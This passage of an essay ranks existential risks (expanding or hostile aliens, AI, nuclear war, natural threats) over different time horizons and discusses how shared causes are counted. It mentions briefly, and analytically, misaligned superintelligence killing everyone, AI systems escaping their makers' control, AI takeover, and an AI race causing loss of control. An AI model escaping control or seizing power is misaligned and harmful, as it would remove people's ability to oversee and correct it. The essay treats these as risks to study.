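These dates assume that human descendants also expand and meet the aliens partway, so people who stayed on Earth would wait longer. Spreading the 1% evenly over the first 6 or 19 million years gives a chance per century of 1 in 6 million to 1 in 19 million. That is 50 to 160 times lower than ÓhÉigeartaigh's figure for a large asteroid impact, so loud aliens rank below asteroids for the coming century even if every meeting would be fatal.

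In the model, each loud civilisation begins as a quiet one. We should expect another quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet ones for every one that becomes loud. We should expect one to be active now only if there are more than 10 million, even if each lasts a million years. Finding another quiet civilisation in our galaxy would therefore be a bad sign for humanity, because it would suggest that civilisations at our stage almost never spread, and extinction is one possible reason.

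Garrett's numbers look extreme here because they would require AI to be an almost perfect filter. Civilisations that last 200 years would have to be thousands of times more numerous than those that last a million years, so one or two civilisations existing at a time would mean more than 10 billion failures for every success.

### The self-indication assumption

A related model gives a gloomier result, but only under a disputed rule called the self-indication assumption. Under this rule, people should reason as though they had been selected at random from all possible observers. A universe with many observers in our situation is then more probable than one with few, simply because we exist. By contrast, the limit on natural extinction risk inferred from humanity's long survival hardly depends on such rules.

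In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) consider the probability q that a civilisation at humanity's stage goes on to expand across the universe, and the speed v at which it does so. If q and v are low, more of the universe remains empty, so more civilisations like ours can arise. The self-indication assumption favours such a universe. In their model, applying it means dividing the probability given to each value of q by q, and the probability given to each value of v by v³, then rescaling so that everything adds up to 100%.

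Suppose someone thinks q, humanity's chance of expanding, is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. Dividing by q gives the lower value ten times the weight of the higher one, so the person should now be 91% confident that q is 5%. Their average estimate of q falls from 27.5% to about 9%.

Olson and Ord then split q into separate chances of getting past each danger, q1, q2 and so on. The same correction applies to each, so every independent cause of failure that all civilisations face becomes more likely. The correction depends on the self-indication assumption, which gives extra weight to universes with more observers like us. Without that weight, there is no reason to divide by q, and the added pessimism disappears.

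Finding expanding civilisations would not raise the risk any further. A survey can count only the civilisations that expanded, and that count depends on both how many reached humanity's stage and what fraction of those went on to expand. The number that reached humanity's stage is so uncertain that the count would not change the estimate of q, whether astronomers found none, one or several. A complete survey that found nothing would restore the original estimate of v. Only humanity's own expansion would restore the estimate of q, and by then the danger would be over.

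The correction affects some threats more than others. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a 99% and a 99.9% chance of surviving nuclear war. The average risk is 0.55%, and dividing by the chance of survival barely changes it. If the same person gives equal weight to a 50% and a 99% chance of surviving AI, the average risk rises from 25.5% to about 34%. The assumption therefore widens the gap between AI and nuclear war for anyone who is less certain about AI. But q measures expansion regardless of who expands. A misaligned AI that killed everyone and then spread across the universe would count as a success in this model, so the correction raises only the risk of AI disasters that aren't followed by expansion.

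Olson and Ord suggest a test. Someone who thinks the highest practical speed is equally likely to be 0.1c or 0.9c should, under the self-indication assumption, become 99.9% confident in the lower speed. They predicted that Breakthrough Starshot, which aimed for 0.2c, would run into frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. The project did stall, but mostly for lack of money, so it supports their prediction weakly at best. If fast interstellar craft turn out to be practical, both the prediction about speed and the extra pessimism about survival will lose credibility.

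### What the searches have found

Astronomers have not confirmed any technosignature, or observable sign of alien technology. They have looked for radio signals and also for waste heat, because a civilisation that used a large share of its galaxy's starlight would have to release the energy again, mostly as infrared radiation. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a few whose heat was consistent with the use of more than 50%.

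This is better evidence than the radio surveys against civilisations or AI systems that take everything they can reach, but it is little evidence against those that use only a few stars. Sandberg and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that such galaxy-wide civilisations are possible, and a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one. On those assumptions, the survey raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to 66%.

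Radio searches might miss civilisations that have survived. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technological change shortens the period in which a search could detect a civilisation. If aliens soon replace radio with something astronomers don't look for, a short detectable period is no evidence that they died out early. That weakens both Garrett's inference from silence to extinction and the case for treating silence as evidence that nobody is nearby.

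#### 3I/ATLAS and the Loeb scale

In 2025, astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object to enter the solar system. Its path attracted attention because it lies within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, which has a 0.2% chance of happening at random, and passes unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, which has a 0.005% chance by one estimate. *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (2025), which Loeb co-wrote, considered whether it was a spacecraft but concluded that a natural object, probably a comet, was "by far the most likely" outcome.

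Small probabilities like these are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone chose the features after seeing the path. Any object has many properties, and a search through enough of them will find a few rare ones. A feature is also evidence of technology only if it is more likely for a spacecraft than for a comet, and nobody knows what paths alien spacecraft would take.

Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *The Loeb Scale*, proposed classifying interstellar objects from 0 to 10. Levels 0 to 3 cover natural objects and increasingly puzzling ones. At level 4, astronomers formally begin to consider whether an object is technological. Levels 5 to 7 cover suspected technology and levels 8 to 10 confirmed technology, with 9 and 10 for objects on course to cause regional or global damage on Earth. They placed 3I/ATLAS and the first known interstellar object, 1I/'Oumuamua, at level 4, and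 the ordinary-looking comet 2I/Borisov at 0. Trivedi and Loeb (2025), in *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale*, turned the levels into a continuous score.

3I/ATLAS was put at level 4 partly because early observations showed dust but no gas, unlike a typical comet. Later observations established that it was active like a comet, and its unusual mix of isotopes was consistent with formation somewhere cold and distant. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026) reports these findings and stresses that a level is not a probability of artificial origin. It treats level 4 as a reason to collect more data while the object is still within reach.

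Szocik and Loeb also discuss Cowie's criticism of the case for an artificial 'Oumuamua. Cowie argues that a poor natural explanation doesn't make an alien one likely, because the alien explanation may be even worse and there may be natural explanations nobody has thought of. Szocik and Loeb accept this criticism, and it also applies to 3I/ATLAS. It limits the scale too, since one of the criteria for level 3 is the lack of a satisfactory natural explanation.

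The Loeb scale borrows its format from the Torino Scale, which rates asteroids by their probability of hitting Earth and the energy of the impact. A ranking of threats needs to know how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. The level 4 rating of 3I/ATLAS on the Loeb scale provides neither, so the object doesn't change where aliens rank. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory may soon find a new interstellar object every few months, and comparing dozens of them would show whether the supposed oddities of 3I/ATLAS are common.

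#### The US files on unidentified aerial phenomena

The US government has released files on unidentified aerial phenomena, but Szocik and Loeb exclude such sightings from their analysis because the conditions of observation, possible errors and social context differ from those of an object that many telescopes can follow for months. A poor recording can leave even a balloon or an aircraft permanently unidentified, so more files of that quality would not strengthen the case for alien visits.

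A UFO file would be evidence of alien visitors if it contained independent measurements good enough to rule out human craft, natural events and faulty instruments. Distance would then no longer protect humanity, because the visitors would already be here. They would also have passed up many chances to attack, which would be some evidence against immediate hostility. Until someone produces such measurements, the files give no reason to rank aliens above AI or nuclear war.

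## How the ranking depends on the time horizon

Most of the estimates so far cover the next hundred years or the period to 2100. Some threats add risk for as long as they exist, while humanity faces others mainly once. The ranking for one century may therefore differ from the ranking for a decade or a million years.

### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risks and transition risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines the terms, a state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. If nobody can deflect asteroids, for example, one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. A state risk is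 therefore a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, while a transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, and the best date depends on the particular danger.

AI is the clearest transition risk. A superintelligent system would either cause a catastrophe or, if it did what people wanted, might be able to prevent later ones. But this assumes that later systems would not bring the same danger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also describes a world in which computers are so cheap and powerful that anyone could build a superintelligence at home. The danger would then return every year, as it does with a state risk.

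Nuclear arsenals are a state risk because a war could start in any year they exist. The risk varies from year to year, though, and two weeks of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 can carry as much risk as decades of ordinary years.

Alien contact includes both state risks and transition risks. Expanding civilisations and old probes that might arrive at any time are a state risk. Running a program from an alien message would be a transition risk, and so would crossing a threshold that activates a hidden probe. A reactive attack is the hardest to classify. Humanity took the dangerous step when it began sending detectable signals, but the harm could arrive centuries later, and every new signal is another chance of being detected.

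### When a small standing risk overtakes a large one-off risk

Suppose humanity faces a single 10% risk this century and also a standing risk of 0.1% per century. After n centuries, the cumulative probability of the standing risk is

1 − 0.999^n

This reaches 10% when n is ln(0.9) ÷ ln(0.999), or about 105.

| Centuries from now | One-off risk | Standing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
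| 105 | 10% | 10% |
| 693 | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |

The inputs are illustrative, though they match Ord's 2020 estimates for AI and nuclear war, which he says could be off by a factor of three. If the AI risk is a third of his estimate and the nuclear risk is three times his, the cumulative risk of nuclear war overtakes the risk from AI after 11 centuries. If the errors are reversed, it takes about 1,070 centuries.

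The constant rate is also an assumption, and a strong one for nuclear war, since nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. If the rate halved every century, the standing risk would add up to no more than 0.2% however long humanity lasted, so it would never overtake the risk ranked above it.

### Would delaying superintelligent AI reduce the total risk?

The two risks also affect each other, because an aligned superintelligence (one that does what its makers intend) might protect humanity from all other dangers. Delaying it would give researchers more time to make it safe but leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. McAleese compared these two effects.

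He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by one percentage point. To estimate the risk that waiting adds, he summed Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters, which come to about 0.3% per century, or 0.003% a year. By these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

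McAleese concludes that, if these state risks were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without much risk building up (about 3% in total, by his figures). But he also assumes that AI risk falls in a straight line, so it would reach zero after 50 years. Waiting the other 950 years would add nearly all of that 3% without reducing AI risk any further.

The comparison is much closer once it includes other dangerous technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies combine to about 8% this century. McAleese notes that this is similar to Ord's 10% for AI, and says that building superintelligence sooner might be safer if these other risks are larger or growing. But whether delaying superintelligence by a year helps depends on how fast each risk changes, which can differ greatly even between risks of similar size. Spread evenly over a century, 8%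 is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the reduction in risk that McAleese expects from a year of safety research.

| Assumption | AI risk removed by a year's delay | Other risk added |
|---|---|---|
| State risks only | 1 point | 0.003 points |
| Other technologies included, spread over a century | 1 point | about 0.08 points |
| The same, with safety research ten times slower | 0.1 points | about 0.08 points |
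| Other technologies all arrive within one decade | 1 point | about 0.8 points |

McAleese says his guesses only need to be of the right order of magnitude because the risks he compares differ by so much. That is true for the state risks, which would still be about 30 times smaller if safety research were ten times slower. For the other technologies, a tenfold error would make the two effects nearly equal. Nobody can check the guesses either. By his assumptions, a superintelligence built today would carry a 46% risk, and no measurement could confirm that the risk has fallen since 2022.

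If superintelligence came first, humanity would face only the AI transition without its help, since it could help with later ones. Waiting might mean facing several dangerous technologies and then AI as well. But rushing would cut the time for safety research. McAleese prefers to slow down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which avoids the trade-off if governments can agree on it. He also warns that computers would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so more groups might be able to build a superintelligence when it ended.

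In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks what would be best for people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without some great medical advance. Suppose someone has 40 years left and a successful superintelligence would give them 400. Even if building it carried an 80% chance of immediate death, their expected remaining life would double to 80 years. In Bostrom's more complex models, accepting a high risk of catastrophe is also often the better choice. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

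This analysis does not address McAleese's question of how to minimise existential risk. Bostrom had planned to study that too, but left it for future work, according to a note with an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A person could accept both analyses and still have to choose between them, because future generations count in only one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds a similar conflict of interests. A risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but selfish people who cared about their own survival should be willing to accept more.

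### Is humanity in a short dangerous period?

Many people who think existential risk is high now also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present the "time of perils", when technology gives a civilisation the power to destroy itself before it has learned to use that power safely. On this view, if humanity survives the next few centuries, it will be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on that expectation. He starts with a model in which every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v, and the risk per century, r, never changes. The expected value of the future is then

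v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20%, that is only four centuries' worth, because humanity would probably not last much longer. At 0.1%, it is 999.

In this model, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. At a risk of 20%, the reduction raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and surviving yields five centuries, counting this one and the expected future. The gain is 2% × 5, or a tenth of a century. At a risk of 2%, the same proportional reduction adds only 0.2 points, but surviving yields 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century.

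The result changes if the danger is temporary. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% when the risk stays at 20% for a while and then falls.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
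| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. These conditions also affect how threats rank by expected harm. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, extinction is about 200 times as bad as a war that kills 5 billion. If the risk stays at 20% per century, and the population stays at 8 billion with lifespans of 80 years, the expected number of future lives is only about 40 billion. Extinction is then about ten times as bad as the war, so the possibility of causing it raises a threat's ranking far less.

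Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Greater wisdom might help, but he thinks supporters of this argument have not explained how wisdom could reduce risk by a large enough factor. Even if a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, its reasons for preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as strong.

Thorstad thinks the best argument that risk will fall is probably Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic one. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that this model ties risk to consumption, while the most feared risks come from new technology. Each country also has an incentive to leave the cost of safety to others. These are good reasons not to take a fall in risk for granted, but they don't show that it won't happen.

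The paper also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period. This is a large gap, because McAleese expects an aligned superintelligence to do this. And a reduction in risk can be worth a lot even if a safe future is unlikely. Someone who gives the most favourable case in the table only a 10% chance should still value the reduction at about 16 centuries.

A very long future, however, requires an extremely low risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing cumulative risk with risk per period. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need an average risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century, far below any estimate for this century.

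### Would settling other stars make humanity safer?

Space settlement is another common reason to expect the risk to fall. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* defends this view against critics who fear that expansion would lead to conflict. An asteroid can't destroy two planets at once, so distant settlements would act as backups for each other. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters. An online *Summary* of his later paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), says that settlements are unlikely to help against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

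In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that settling other star systems would eventually increase the danger. Some catastrophes could spread from one system to all the others, including hostile self-replicating machines, misaligned superintelligence, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Distance doesn't protect anyone from these, and it makes the settlers harder to govern. If each independent system has even a tiny chance of starting such a catastrophe per century, the probability that at least one does approaches 100% as the number of systems and centuries grows. Stone therefore wants a ban on interstellar travel until humanity has a way to govern the whole galaxy.

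In the comments, Toby Ord offered a simple model that includes both the usual view and Stone's. In it, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a 1 in a million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so civilisation ends only if every planet fails in the same century or one of them starts a galaxy-wide disaster.

| Planets | Risk to the whole civilisation per century |
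|---|---|
| 1 | about 10% |
| 2 | about 1% |
| 6 | about 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1 million | about 63% |

The numbers are arbitrary, as Ord said, but the pattern is convincing. The first few settlements add a lot of safety, but after that each new one adds more danger than protection. Ord suggested that most settlements could be places where nobody could start a galaxy-wide disaster, such as low-technology societies or virtual worlds run by machines.

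Other commenters questioned whether the galaxy-wide dangers are real. Lukas Finnveden thinks defenders may have the advantage in space. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny target, and the target can avoid it by moving unpredictably. He also pointed out that Stone's 50% for vacuum decay came from a survey about whether it is possible in principle, and that the experts surveyed thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden answered that the laws also allow black holes heavier than everything in the observable universe, which nobody could ever build.

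Another commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that Stone treats the chances as more independent than they are. If vacuum decay is impossible, a billion settlements are as safe from it as one. If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of being impossible and a 50% chance of having a rate of 0.2% per century, its average rate is 0.1%. The probability that it happens within 1,000 centuries is then 43%, compared with 63% in the earlier example, and it can't exceed 50% however long the period. This is a strong reply to the claim that disaster is inevitable. Stone answered that a civilisation could never tell whether its risk was zero or just extremely small.

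The most practical objection is that people could send AI monitors with the settlers to stop them doing anything dangerous. Finnveden expects humanity to have very capable AI long before it settles many stars, if it solves the alignment problem. If he is right, Stone's danger depends largely on how the AI transition goes. Stone explained that by "probably" he meant just over 50%. His argument is better as a warning about careless expansion than as a forecast.

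He also claims that humanity has no long-term future if aliens exist, because they could start the same catastrophes and humans couldn't stop them. If he is right, aliens would rank above AI over billions of years. But the replies about defence and physics also apply to alien attacks, and the long survival of life on Earth suggests that such catastrophes are at least rare here.

### Orders for a decade, a century and a million years

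The table extends the earlier estimates to three periods by holding the yearly rates constant. The AI row uses Ord's 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, so the figure rises to 20% once the period is long enough that superintelligence is nearly certain to arrive. The last row shows the chance of meeting an expanding civilisation in Hanson and colleagues' model, whether or not the meeting is harmful.

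| Threat | 10 years | 100 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | a fifth of the chance that superintelligence arrives | 10% | up to 20% |
| Nuclear war | 0.01% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| All natural threats | 0.001% | 0.01% | 63% |
| Asteroids and comets alone | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| Meeting expanding aliens | 1 in 60 million or less | 1 in 6 million or less | about 0.2% or less |

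For the next decade, nuclear war is the strongest candidate for the deadliest threat if the ranking covers global catastrophes, because the weapons are ready and a war could kill billions without ending humanity. For existential risk, AI ranks first on Ord's figures if superintelligence has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of arriving in that time and its effects are quick. For someone who thinks nuclear war is twenty times as dangerous as Ord does, that threshold would be 1 in 100. The tournament superforecasters put nuclear war ahead for 2030, but they had underestimated AI progress.

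Over a century, AI ranks above nuclear war as an existential risk, by a wide margin in Ord's estimates and a smaller one in the tournament's. Natural threats come next and expanding aliens last. A reactive attack could rank higher than the table shows, but only if hostile civilisations are common nearby.

Nuclear war's first place over a million years is the least believable ranking, because it requires the arsenals and the rate of war to stay the same throughout. If nuclear war is left out, natural threats rank first over that period, overtaking AI after roughly 100,000 to 220,000 years if humans never learn to protect themselves. The rate assumed for natural threats has better support, since the genus *Homo* has already survived for about 2 million years. Asteroids rank above expanding aliens in all three periods, and the risk from aliens would take hundreds of millions of years to match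 the risk from AI.

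## When one threat works through another

Listing AI and nuclear war in separate rows of a table presupposes that every catastrophe has one cause. A nuclear war that an AI system helped to start belongs in both rows, so it may be counted twice, a problem Benthall warned about. AI could make war more likely, and rivalry between states could make an AI disaster more likely, so such cases may be a large part of the total risk, and counting them twice could substantially overstate it.

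### Risk factors

An existential risk factor is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it could not cause one on its own. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons or to develop worse ones.

In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he imagined pressing a button that would rule out such a war for the next hundred years. He guessed that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. With his total of 1 in 6, that comes to

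1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60

or about 1.7 percentage points. His estimate for nuclear war is only 0.1%. By his own numbers, then, most of the existential risk from great-power war comes through other threats, such as AI and engineered pandemics, and the nuclear row of his table leaves it out.

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) multiplies the probabilities of the steps from war to disaster and reaches a similar figure of 1 to 2% by 2100. More than 99% of that risk comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet, some of which may use AI. If the chance that someone invents such weapons is 50%, the midpoints of the post's ranges show how war adds to the danger.

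| | Chance of deployment | Chance that deployment causes an existential catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a great-power war | 50% | about 13% | 3.2% |
| Without one | 17.5% | about 7.5% | 0.7% |

The post gives a 35% chance of a serious war between great powers by 2100, which makes the average risk about 1.5%. Ruling out war would only lower it to 0.7%, because someone could still deploy the weapons in peacetime. The author expects more research to change some of these probabilities by a factor of ten. Several academics disliked the model, partly because it ignores feedback, which may be the most important part for AI. For example, a new technology could raise tension between the countries developing it.

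Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that even AI systems far short of human level can increase existential risk. If two nuclear powers competed over AI and the competition became military, a nuclear first strike would become more likely. The same competition would reward developers for cutting corners on safety, which could be catastrophic if they were still doing so when someone built artificial general intelligence. It would also take money and attention away from work on other dangers.

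Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew the links between threats as a diagram, in which tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. That is a reason to study interstate tension first, but counting the links doesn't measure how much risk each one carries. Their paper calls such comparisons speculative and gives no probabilities.

### The AI race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn the United States against racing China to build superintelligence. The United States could lose the race or provoke a war, or either country could build a system that nobody can control. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of losing and of war, but loss of control is a new risk, and it would be a disaster for the winner as well.

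Automated weapons would make war more dangerous by leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a government might let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Several countries have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that was falling behind might want something similar. AI might judge more calmly than a frightened leader, but Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's view that a program based on the assumption that opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

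AI could also feed leaders bad information. An enemy could manipulate the systems they rely on, and a third party could spread convincing fakes, which might make a false warning harder to recognise. None of the 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010 involved AI in any of these ways.

Another danger is uncertainty about who is stronger. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. One side might also fear that the other's AI could soon find its submarines or shoot down all its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if they relied on superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack.

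They are less sure that a country would start a war just to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. An attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China, and an AI race would add to the tension there.

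Rivalry can also make AI more dangerous, and the fear of losing a war could cause an AI disaster even if no war breaks out. Building powerful AI is faster without regard for safety, so a race would leave less time for alignment research. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

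Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to build up a lead so that it could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. Those are good objections to relying on a lead, but a country that slows down alone still has to worry about a less careful rival.

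Much depends on whether China is racing, which Rendall and colleagues consider unclear. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. They recommend that governments share safety research even with rivals, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The argument for sharing is strong because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

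### Would people do the killing?

In September 2026, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, ranked the ways AI could lead to human extinction. He thought the most probable was that humans would turn on each other. A ranking that classified deaths by who did the killing would therefore list his leading AI scenario under war. The scenario may still be unlikely, since he judged it only more probable than the others.

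Researchers at RAND examined how AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer reports in Scientific American that they found extinction very hard to cause, though not quite impossible, and that they don't think AI could cause it with nuclear weapons. This is compatible with Walsh's order, because people could also attack each other with engineered diseases. But if Vermeer is right, nuclear wars started by AI belong mainly on a list of global catastrophes, and AI and nuclear war overlap much less on a list of extinction risks.

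### Three ways to count a shared catastrophe

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 1% from AI alone, 2% from war alone and 3% from events that need both. These cases don't overlap, so the total is 6%.

| Method | AI | War | Both together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the shared part under AI | 4% | 2% | – | 6% |
| Count it under war | 1% | 5% | – | 6% |
| Count it under each | 4% | 5% | – | 9% |
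| Report it separately | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Ask how far the total would fall without one factor | 4 points | 5 points | – | not meant to be added |

AI is twice as dangerous as war in the first row and a fifth as dangerous in the second, even though both rows describe the same world. Including the shared 3% under both threats counts it twice and gives an incorrect total of 9%.

Exclusive categories, as in the first two rows, keep the sum correct but need a rule for sorting shared cases. An AI-triggered nuclear war goes under war if the rule is based on what killed people, and under AI if it is based on AI's involvement. The *Lancet* commissioners take roughly the second approach when they count a pandemic engineered with AI as malicious AI use. Authors don't always make their rule clear. Ord's chapter on AI mentions developers who want to win wars and people who misuse powerful systems,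 and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the question of whether his 1 in 10 includes such cases.

Even a clear rule for classifying risks can give an arbitrary answer. If fear of China led an American company to rush out an AI system that mistook a radar signal for an attack, the result could be a nuclear war and a famine caused by nuclear winter. Classifying this catastrophe by either its first or its last cause would put it under human conflict, even though better AI would have prevented it.

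Reporting the shared part separately avoids this choice. In the example, it also shows that the combination is the largest danger, which a table with only two rows would not show. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly. There can be up to seven rows for three threats and up to 31 for five.

The probabilities in most of those rows would be close to zero, though. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord points out that if two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both happening is only 1 in 10,000. A combination of rare events should have its own row only if one makes the other more likely or they have a common cause. The ranking can therefore leave out an asteroid impact during an AI takeover, but it should include the combination of AI and war because each may help to bring about the other.

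The last row of the table uses Ord's imaginary button. Without AI, the total would fall from 6% to 2%, and without war it would fall to 1%, so war ranks first. Each reduction is measured with the other threat still present, so the two can add up to 9 points without double counting. As Ord says of such contributions, "they don't have to add to one". If war had already been eliminated, eliminating AI would lower the total by only 1 more point.

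The two threats' shares can be made to add up by averaging over the order in which they are counted. AI accounts for 4 points if it is counted first and 1 if it is counted second, an average of 2.5. War accounts for 5 or 2, an average of 3.5. This splits the shared 3% equally and gives the correct total of 6%, but no policy would reduce the risk by 2.5 points.

The button is the most useful of these methods for deciding what to work on, but it can make almost anything look important. When Eevee🔹 (2022) asked an online forum *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, one commenter replied that society's failure to prioritize existential risk could count as a risk factor as large as all the risks combined. Knowing this wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. Ord similarly worries that the idea of risk factors could draw people away from specific, neglected dangers and into general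 good causes.

The other weakness is that removing a factor also removes any good it does. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. If AI would have prevented wars that carried 1 point of existential risk, removing it would lower the total by 3 points instead of 4.

Nobody can simply eliminate the threat from AI or from war, so a more realistic aim is to break the link between them, for example by keeping AI out of launch decisions. If that prevented every shared catastrophe in the example, the total would fall by 3 points, more than from eliminating all the risk from war alone. A ranking that lists AI and war separately doesn't show this option.

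### An attack by an alien AI

Alien threats raise the same problem. If Naudé is right that any advanced aliens humans meet will probably be AI systems, nearly every alien attack would also be an AI attack. Some of the attackers would be misaligned AIs that had escaped the control of the aliens who built them.

Asking what would happen without one factor helps to sort these cases. If an alien AI sent weapons to Earth regardless of what humans were doing, stopping AI development here would make no difference, so the attack counts as an alien threat. A hidden probe that attacks when humans build self-improving AI is a shared case, because the attack requires both the probe and human AI. A message that contains a hostile program can do harm only if aliens send it and people run it. A complete ban on building AI would help in that case only if it also covered programs that arrived from space.

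The choice of category matters far more for aliens than for AI. Suppose the chance of an attack by an alien AI this century is 1 in 1 million, the same as Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets. Counting it under AI would raise Ord's 10% estimate for AI only to 10.0001%. But if all alien attackers are AI systems, the estimate for aliens would fall from 1 in 1 million to zero.

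## Whether the rankings are meaningful

A ranking that counts every shared catastrophe correctly can still mislead if its probabilities are poor. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard and assessed the methods behind them. They found no method that is best for every purpose, and complained that researchers often repeat badly made estimates when better ones exist.

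### How researchers arrive at a probability

Some methods need almost no evidence about particular threats. The best known is the doomsday argument, which assumes that a person alive today is unlikely to be among the first 5% of all humans who will ever live. If so, there will probably be fewer than 19 future people for each person born so far. Versions of the argument range from one that gives humanity a less than 2.5% chance of failing to last another 5,100 years to one that gives it a 20% chance of failing to survive the next century. The Great Filter argument is another such method. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper for a probability based on this argument, but Beard and colleagues found that the paper's author had never published it and that no copy was available online.

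Models start from things that people can observe. The simplest extend a historical record, as Clauset did with wars, or multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster and joins its possible causes with "and" and "or". A Bayesian network also allows causes to affect each other, which would suit the links between AI and war, but nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly. Researchers also adapt large existing models, such as those of the climate or of asteroid orbits.

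The remaining methods rely on opinion. A researcher can give a personal estimate, average the answers to a survey, or organise a more careful discussion. In the Delphi technique, for instance, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's reasons and then answer again.

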